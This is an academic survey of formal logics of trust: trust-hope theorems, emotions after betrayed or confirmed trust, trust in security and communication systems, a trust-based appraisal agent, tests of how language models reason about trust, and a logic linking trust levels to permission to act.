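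The definitions work only if φ has a date. "Just learned" means i believes something now and did not believe it a moment ago. A collector waiting for a stamp already believes he does not have it. When the post comes without it, he learns nothing about whether he has it, so he cannot count as disappointed. He also counts as fearing he will not have the stamp even if he is sure it will come tomorrow, because Eventually includes the present, when he does not have it. If φ is "the stamp comes by Friday", both problems disappear.

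### Why trust implies hope

Bonnefon and colleagues prove that whoever trusts j to achieve φ by doing α also hopes that φ. Their logic treats time as linear, so each possible course of events has exactly one next moment. Next φ means that φ holds at that moment, and After_{j:α} φ is short for Does_{j:α}⊤ → Next φ. The proof takes four steps:

1. Trust includes Goal_i φ, which is the first half of hope.
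2. Trust includes the belief that j is capable of α, written ¬After_{j:α}⊥. Expanding the abbreviation gives

```
¬After_{j:α}⊥  =  ¬(Does_{j:α}⊤ → Next ⊥)
               =  Does_{j:α}⊤ ∧ ¬Next ⊥
               =  Does_{j:α}⊤
```

   The last line follows because a contradiction never holds at the next moment. So i believes that j is about to do α.

3. Trust also includes the belief that if j is about to do α, φ holds next. So i believes Next φ, and therefore Eventually φ.
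4. Since i's beliefs do not contradict one another, i does not believe that φ will never hold. This is Poss_i Eventually φ, the second half of hope.

The proof is valid, but by step 3 the truster is already certain of success, and step 4 only weakens that certainty to possibility. A woman who is certain that her friend will arrive at six would not normally say she hopes so. This truster also has nothing to fear, although Castelfranchi (2006), in *Why We Need a Non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, links trust with fear as well as hope.

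The problem arises in step 2, where "j can do α" becomes "j is about to do α". In branching time, the present can have several futures, and j can do α if she does it in at least one of them. Lorini and Demolombe's 2008 logic separates Does from After for this reason. But branching time alone does not remove the certainty, because Bonnefon and colleagues also require common belief between truster and trustee that the trustee is about to act. Even without that condition, the axiom that people do what they can do and prefer to be doing has the same effect.

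Dropping the axiom as well would make the truster less certain, but it would also undermine the theorem, because a truster could then believe that j is able and willing but will not act, and that φ will never happen. Letting people hope for anything that happens in some possible future would preserve the theorem, but they could then hope for things they were sure would not happen.

*Relation of Trust and Social Emotions*, a companion paper by the same authors, makes a small change that works better. It requires only that the truster not believe that j is incapable, and it omits the condition about common belief. In linear time, this means that the truster does not rule out j's acting. Since the truster believes that φ will follow if j acts, the truster does not rule out φ either, and hope follows without certainty. However, the condition on capability is now very weak. A boss who thinks that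 his assistant is almost certainly too ill to work can still satisfy it.

Graded belief deals with the problem more directly. Dastani and Lorini (2012), in *A logic of emotions*, say that an agent hopes its own action will have a desirable result if it believes this with a strength above zero but below the maximum. At the maximum, the agent feels joy instead. They do not discuss trust, but their definition extends naturally to another person's action. Suppose the maximum is 5, and a collector believes with strength 4 that a dealer will send a stamp and with strength 2 that the stamp will reach him if sent. His belief that he will receive it has the lower strength, 2, so he hopes for it. If both beliefs had strength 5, he would feel joy. The theorem then holds for trust that falls short of certainty, as most trust between people does.

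This definition excludes some ordinary hopes. Someone with a lottery ticket hopes to win without believing, even weakly, that she will. *Hope* criticizes theories that treat hope as a kind of positive expectation, and the definition by Bonnefon and colleagues covers the lottery case because it requires only possibility. The best fix is to keep their definition and add that the person is not certain of φ. Trust short of certainty then still implies hope, and the ticket holder still counts as hoping.

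### When trust fails and distrust proves wrong

If i trusted j a moment ago and now learns that φ is false, i is disappointed. This follows because the earlier trust implies an earlier hope, and disappointment is hope followed by learning that the hoped-for outcome is false. Bonnefon and colleagues state the theorem for cases in which i believes that j did α, but the proof does not depend on that belief. They need the more general version for their own example, in which a businessman's partner fails to arrive on time.

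They also prove that distrust based on ability implies fear, and that this fear turns into relief if the action succeeds. They do not extend this to distrust based on intention. A boss who believes that his assistant does not intend to write a report need not fear going without one, since someone else may write it.

Anger requires a norm as well as a goal. In the companion paper, i is angry at j when i believes that j did something she ought not to have done, that i wanted to avoid the result, and that it might not have happened if j had refrained. Betrayed trust leads to anger because the truster already has the goal and believes that refraining would protect it. For example, a driver on a one-way street trusts others not to come the wrong way, and is angry when someone does and damages the car. The definition also covers anger at people who fail to do what they should, but it doesn't cover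 the robber, since the nurse has no duty to stay downstairs.

Ben-Naim and colleagues define regret similarly, as believing that one is responsible for something one wanted to avoid. A collector whose stamp never arrives may therefore be angry at the dealer for keeping his money and also regret having paid in advance.

Gratitude is the counterpart of anger. Agent i is grateful to j when i believes that j did something praiseworthy that i expected to bring about φ, i wanted φ, and φ is now true. The companion paper proves that i is grateful when i had believed that j did not intend to act, but j then did something praiseworthy and φ came about. The proof never uses the belief that j did not intend to act, so the same argument shows that i is grateful to a trusted person who does the same thing. The logic therefore gives no reason to expect more gratitude after distrust.

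### What readers thought Mr. Boss would feel

Both papers report what appears to be the same online survey of 100 people, 70% of whom answered in Vietnamese and the rest in French. Each participant read eight stories about Mr. Boss, who needs a financial report for a meeting and asks Mr. Support to put it on his desk by the next morning. The stories varied in whether Mr. Boss believed that Mr. Support intended to write the report, whether he believed that Mr. Support was able to, and whether the report was there in the morning. Participants then rated, on a six-point scale from "Not at all" to "Totally", how strongly Mr. Boss would feel each of seven emotions.

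The researchers counted a story as trust if Mr. Boss believed in both the intention and the ability, and as distrust for the other three combinations. The mean ratings were as follows.

| Emotion | Success after trust | Success after distrust | Failure after trust | Failure after distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 4.9 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Relief | 2.8 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Disappointment | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
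| Anger | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Gratitude | 3.7 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Trust made failure more disappointing and more infuriating, and distrust made success more of a relief. All three effects are statistically significant (p < .001). The effect on disappointment is much larger than the effect on relief, though the paper swaps the two effect sizes. Satisfaction depended almost entirely on whether the report was there. The companion paper reports that distrust increases gratitude (p < .01), but the evidence is weaker than that, because its test statistic, F(1,98) = 3.2, corresponds to a p-value of about .08.

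The survey measured what people think someone in Mr. Boss's position would feel. This is suitable evidence about the ordinary meaning of words like "relief", but it does not show what people feel when someone lets them down. It also does not test the definition of trust, since the stories never use the word and the researchers decided which stories counted as cases of trust. Participants did not rate hope, so the survey did not test the theorem that trust implies hope. The theorems also concern whether an emotion is present, while the survey compared how strong it was.

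Most of the results would also fit the view that trust is just a probability. If Mr. Boss thinks the report will probably be there, its absence will disappoint him more, whatever his reasons for expecting it. Gratitude is the exception. When the report was there, participants expected Mr. Boss to feel more grateful if he had doubted Mr. Support's intention (p < .001), but doubts about Mr. Support's ability made no detectable difference. Either doubt lowers the probability of success, so that probability alone cannot explain the result. The result supports separating willingness from capability. However, the companion paper's definition of gratitude cannot explain it either, because it leaves out what the grateful person had believed about the other's intentions.

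## Trust in artificial systems

Of the four conditions for trusting someone to act, willingness is the hardest to apply to a machine. A driver can want to get home and believe that a navigation app can find a route there, but it is odd to say that the app intends to find one. Castelfranchi and Falcone allowed for this in 2000 by requiring the truster to believe that the trustee will actually do what is needed, which is a belief about willingness only if the trustee has a mind. *From Manifesta to Krypta* similarly holds that trust requires a theory of the trustee's mind if the trustee is a person, or of how it works if it is a tool.

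### Trust or mere reliance

The three-clause definition of trust in *From cognitive trust theories to computational trust*, by Hübner, Lorini and colleagues, seems to suit a driver's trust in a navigation app. The driver wants to get home, believes the app is about to give directions, and believes that following them leads home. But the derivation of this definition uses the axiom that agents do only what they prefer to do. Applied to a thermostat, the axiom implies that the thermostat prefers to switch on the heating. It is simpler to keep the axiom for people and adopt the three clauses directly as the definition of trust in a machine.

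Many philosophers would call the result reliance and keep the word "trust" for something more. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen says that most accounts require the truster to credit the trustee with a quality such as goodwill, which only agents have. Nguyen thinks that people can also trust objects, as a climber trusts a rope when she stops asking herself whether it will hold. A climber who is convinced that the rope will hold but keeps worrying about it would meet all three of Lorini's conditions and still lack Nguyen's attitude.

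Castelfranchi and Falcone (2020), in *Trust*, maintain that trust applies to instruments and technologies. Elsewhere they call reliance on objects and tools "non-social trust" and treat it as the basis for more complex social forms of trust that involve morality and reputation. Both they and the philosophers recognize that trusting a friend involves more than trusting a rope, so their disagreement is partly about how to use the word "trust".

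*Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) lists four things that a concept of trust should do: distinguish trust from reliance, explain things, fit people's emotional responses and account for distrust. The definition's three clauses do well on explanation and distrust. A driver who thinks that the app's maps are out of date doubts its power, and one who thinks that it will crash doubts that it will act. The clauses only partly fit people's emotions. The driver can be disappointed in the app, but anger also requires a belief that the trustee broke a norm. A driver angry about a wrong turn can direct that anger at the company, which has duties to its customers. The definition fails to distinguish trust from reliance, but Castelfranchi and Falcone would say that for tools there is no distinction.

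Donati argues that dealing with autonomous agents is morally more complex than relying on an inanimate object. She rejects both the dismissal of trust in them as misplaced and the use of frameworks for "genuine" trust. There is also a practical reason not to treat an AI system just like a rope: distinguishing what it can do from what it will do helps identify the right remedy when it fails, even if it has no intentions. As with the two couriers, an assistant that doesn't search a database it can access needs a different remedy from one that has no access.

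### Security and communication

In *Trust and Norms in the Context of Computer Security* (2008), Lorini and Demolombe treat trust as an expectation about the trustee's properties, which can rest on the trustee's motives or on its disposition to follow norms. They distinguish positive trust, that the trustee will do something, from negative trust, that it will refrain. Negative trust is relevant because computer security often concerns what people and programs must not do. They use the model to formalize security properties and study how these relate to trust.

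Confidentiality shows how a security property can rest on norms. In his AAMAS paper, Demolombe defines trust in someone's honesty as the belief that they do only what they have permission to do. If E_j φ means that j brings it about that φ, and Perm means "it is permitted that", the definition is

```
Bel_i (E_j φ → Perm E_j φ)
```

Suppose that i is a patient, j is a hospital's record server and φ is "an outsider sees the patient's file". The patient can then reason as follows:

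1. The patient trusts the server's honesty about φ, and so believes that if it shows the file to an outsider, it has permission to do so.
2. The patient believes that the hospital's rules forbid this, which is ¬Perm E_j φ.
3. The patient therefore believes ¬E_j φ, that the server will not show the file to an outsider.

The argument does not rely on the server's beliefs or intentions, so it applies equally to a clerk and a program. However, it covers only disclosures that the server causes. A nurse could still read the file aloud, so a patient who expects the file to stay secret has to trust everyone with access to it.

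Availability can similarly be explained in terms of obedience, which means doing whatever one is obliged to do. If the server is obliged to show the file to the patient's doctor, and the patient trusts the server to be obedient, the patient expects the doctor to get the file. A crashed server is honest, because it does nothing without permission, but it is not obedient. The patient needs the server to have both properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

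Lorini and Demolombe also extended their analysis in 2008 from information sources to the communication systems that carry messages. A message can fail because its source is wrong or because something happens to it on the way. To separate the two, let Sent_{j,i} φ mean that j really sent i the message φ, and let Inf_{j,i} φ mean that i received φ as a message from j. The validity of what i receives then follows from two beliefs:

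```
Inf_{j,i} φ → Sent_{j,i} φ      (the channel does not forge or alter messages)
Sent_{j,i} φ → φ                (what j sends is true)
```

The first link, Inf_{j,i} φ → Sent_{j,i} φ, did not hold for the false tweet about the White House, so readers could lose trust in the Associated Press's Twitter account without losing any in its reporters. The converse, Sent_{j,i} φ → Inf_{j,i} φ, means that messages always arrive, which is a condition for learning from silence.

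In *Computer-mediated trust in self-interested expert recommendations* (2010), Ben-Naim, Bonnefon, Herzig, Leblois and Lorini study advice that people receive through a computer from experts with something to gain. Even a perfect channel cannot stop such experts from misleading people. Self-interest can make experts less sincere without making them less competent, so a diploma does not show that their advice is sincere. Checking an expert's past recommendations is more useful, provided that the expert had a similar stake in them, since an adviser who earns a commission on one fund may still be honest about all the others.

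### An agent that decides whom to trust

Hübner and colleagues made the machine the truster, whereas in the security examples a person trusts a machine. They wrote their agent in Jason, a programming language built around beliefs, goals and plans, and entered it in the ART testbed, a simulated market for appraising paintings. Each agent receives paintings from clients but has more expertise in some eras than others, so it has to ask its competitors, who may lie, for opinions. Accurate appraisals attract more clients and so earn more money.

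The program turns each clause of the definition into something it can compute:

- **Goal.** Evaluating the painting is among the agent's current intentions.
- **Action.** The competitor has answered more than 90% of the agent's earlier requests. The share it answered is the strength of the belief that it will answer this one.
- **Power.** The agent considers the competitor sincere, and the competitor's "image" for that era is above 0.5. The image is the strength of the belief that its opinion will help.

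Every image starts at 0.5. After each round in which the competitor gives an opinion, the agent averages the old image with the accuracy of the new opinion, which is 1 minus the relative error. Suppose a competitor has answered 19 of 20 requests (0.95) and, in its first opinion on an era, values a painting at 120 when its real value is 100. The error is 0.2 and the accuracy 0.8, so the image rises from 0.5 to 0.65. The agent's trust is as strong as the weaker of its two beliefs, so it is 0.65.

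The program leaves out much of the theory. Like the three-clause definition, it doesn't separate capability from intention. It treats an error of more than ten times the painting's real value as a sign of insincerity, although an incompetent appraiser might make the same error honestly. It also ignores reputation. Since it can't trust a competitor without a record, it fills any gaps by choosing at random among competitors it considers sincere.

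Hübner and colleagues ran two experiments and averaged ten runs of each. In the first, their agent finished second against the four best entrants from the 2008 ART contest, one honest agent and one cheating agent. The second compared four versions of the agent. One used the whole definition, one only the belief in power, one only the belief in action, and one trusted everybody. Their competitors were four honest agents, one cheating agent and two "lazy" agents, which claimed to be experts but never answered.

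The full version earned the most. After about eight rounds it rarely asked the lazy agents for opinions, while the version that considered only power kept asking them as often as the honest ones. Hübner and colleagues conclude that an agent does better with all the ingredients of trust than with some of them. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because they removed only two ingredients, and one of those detects exactly the fault the lazy agents had. A purely statistical program that recorded response rates and accuracy separately could also have avoided the lazy agents. The result is evidence against using one overall score, but it doesn't show that the agent needed a theory of its competitors' minds.

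### Asking language models about trust

To program the definition into an agent, somebody must decide in advance what counts as evidence for each belief. In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025), Debnath, Cranefield, Lorini and colleagues tested whether large language models could judge trust directly from a conversation. They gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Gemma 2 a description of trust based on Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, with instructions to consider willingness, competence and safety, where safety means that the other person poses no harm.

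Castelfranchi and Falcone's work describes a sense of safety and goodwill as part of the nucleus of trust, although safety is not among the four conditions. Lorini and Demolombe's negative trust could express safety as the belief that the trustee will refrain from doing harm. The description does not list power as a separate factor, so the study could not test whether models distinguish the ability to act from the ability to achieve the intended result.

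The researchers gave the models five invented dialogues between Professor Hayes and Alex, a prospective PhD student. Alex presents a vague proposal, improves it, receives a three-week task, misses a second deadline without asking for help, and leaves for a job in industry. After each dialogue, the researchers asked the models what each person's goals were, how much the two trusted each other and how they could increase that trust. The researchers carried a summary of each answer forward to the next dialogue.

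Debnath and colleagues scored the answers for the first and fourth dialogues from 0 (entirely wrong) to 3 (a complete match with the first author's answers). GPT-4o did best on the first, with 2 for willingness and 3 for everything else. On the fourth, it scored 3 for the overall level of trust and 2 for goals, but only 1 for safety. The other models' scores follow, with the first dialogue before the slash and the fourth after it.

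| Judgment | Llama 3.3 | Mixtral | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 3 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 3 / 3 |
| Willingness | 2 / 1 | 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| Competence | 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Safety | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| Level of trust | 3 / 3 | 3 / 1 | 2 / 3 |

Llama and Mixtral did worse on the dialogue about the missed deadline, where it matters more whether Alex is unable or unwilling to do the work. Llama still got the level of trust right while scoring 1 for both willingness and competence, but most of its reasons did not match the standard. This is a weakness if the purpose is to find out how to repair the relationship.

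Debnath and colleagues also report a hallucination. After the first dialogue, GPT-4o listed a clear methodological approach among the points the professor wanted Alex to address, though the professor had not mentioned one. The mistake is mild, since he had asked for "a clear, practical plan". In the same answer, GPT-4o made a more revealing error about safety by discussing medical privacy and regulation instead of whether Alex and the professor might harm each other. The first author's answer also mentions privacy rules, so GPT-4o received full marks for departing from the definition in its instructions.

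In the second part of the study, the models planned how to win trust. GPT-4o, playing a new assistant professor who wanted to recruit a student, proposed to reply warmly, share her publications, explain the funding and introduce the student to her research group. It scored 3 for goals, willingness and competence, and 2 for safety. Llama and Gemma scored only 1 for competence. As the student, GPT-4o suggested showing how her research fitted the professor's, sending regular updates and delivering documents promptly. These plans are sensible, but no student or professor responded to them, so the scores do not show that they would work. Even if they did work, that would not show that the planner deserved the trust, because a fraud could follow the same advice.

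The study is a pilot in which one person's answers set the standard and only two of the five dialogues received scores. Newer models have since superseded all four that were tested. Later tests suggest that newer models are good at some related tasks. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models used a history of past interactions to work out which of four other agents to trust. On a set of very hard science questions, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded more than 85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Two small Qwen models succeeded 40–52.5% of the time.

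In *LLM4Trust* (2026), the best combinations of model and prompt answered questions about the properties of trust with nearly 100% accuracy. The hardest questions were about when trust passes from one person to another and how to combine several trust ratings. Worked examples and an explanation of the rules helped. But neither kind of question requires a model to judge whether a person lacks skill or commitment.

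In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) examined how a language model represents trust internally. They chose GPT-J-6B, an old and small model, because its internal activations can be inspected. For each concept, such as trust or willingness, they generated 100 one-line stories that showed it and 100 that showed its opposite, all about two colleagues named Katherine and Alice. They used the difference between the model's average activations for the two sets as the direction for that concept. They then measured how closely the direction for trust matched the directions for the concepts in five theories of trust, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

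Castelfranchi's theory ranked first with an average of 0.73, followed by the computer scientist Stephen Marsh's with 0.70. Willingness (0.89) and competence (0.85) were both close to trust. However, the ranking depends on which words the researchers assigned to each theory. They put "expectation", which scored 0.22, on Marsh's list but not on Castelfranchi's, although their 2025 paper says that Castelfranchi and Falcone view trust as a positive expectation. Adding the word would lower Castelfranchi's average to 0.68 and put Marsh's theory first. GPT-J's association of trust with both willingness and competence doesn't depend on the lists, but it doesn't show that the model can distinguish a lack of willingness from a lack of competence.

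### Trust as permission to act

An organization that uses artificial agents also has to decide what to let them do. Costantini and Pitoni address this in L-DINF, a logic of cooperating agents that builds partly on Lorini's work with Philippe Balbiani and David Fernández-Duque on agents with limited resources. They add the formula trust_K(j, τ), which means that evaluator K gives agent j the trust level τ. There are five levels, from very low to very high. A separate policy authority sets thresholds for each action, and two of them determine what j may do:

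- If j's level is at or above the autonomy threshold, j may act alone.
- If it is between the blocking and autonomy thresholds, someone else should do the action.
- If it is at or below the blocking threshold, j may not act.

In their example, a sensor reports that an intruder has compromised a computer, and a junior analyst could respond by disconnecting it from the network. The analyst's level is medium, which is above the low blocking threshold for this action but below the very high autonomy threshold, so the analyst must delegate. A senior colleague with a very high level takes over and restricts the computer's network access instead, which is less disruptive. If the authority raised the blocking threshold to medium, the rule would block the analyst, even though neither the analyst's skills nor K's opinion had changed. A reviewer can therefore see whether the decision came from the evaluation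 or from the policy.

Lorini defines trust by the truster's goal and beliefs, whereas in L-DINF it is a basic predicate whose value comes from outside the logic. In L-DINF, an agent also has only one trust level for each evaluator. If a surgeon has a higher level than a secretary, the surgeon passes every trust threshold that the secretary passes, including the one for managing the calendar. Roles can prevent the surgeon from managing the calendar, but the logic cannot express that the evaluator trusts each of them more than the other in their own job.

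The two logics also relate trust and intention in opposite ways. For Lorini, i's trust depends on what i believes about j's intention. In L-DINF, j intends an action exactly when j can carry it out and K trusts j enough. If a resentful employee has a very low trust level, and the threshold for intending to wipe a server is any higher, L-DINF cannot represent him as intending to wipe it, though it can still represent that he did. Security staff need to be able to describe such a person. The problem would disappear if trust determined only what an agent may do, not what it intends.

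With that change, the two approaches could be combined. Costantini and Pitoni deliberately leave the method of evaluation open, so K could derive the analyst's level from graded beliefs about capability, power and willingness. K could also record those beliefs to show whether the analyst needs practice or a clearer order.
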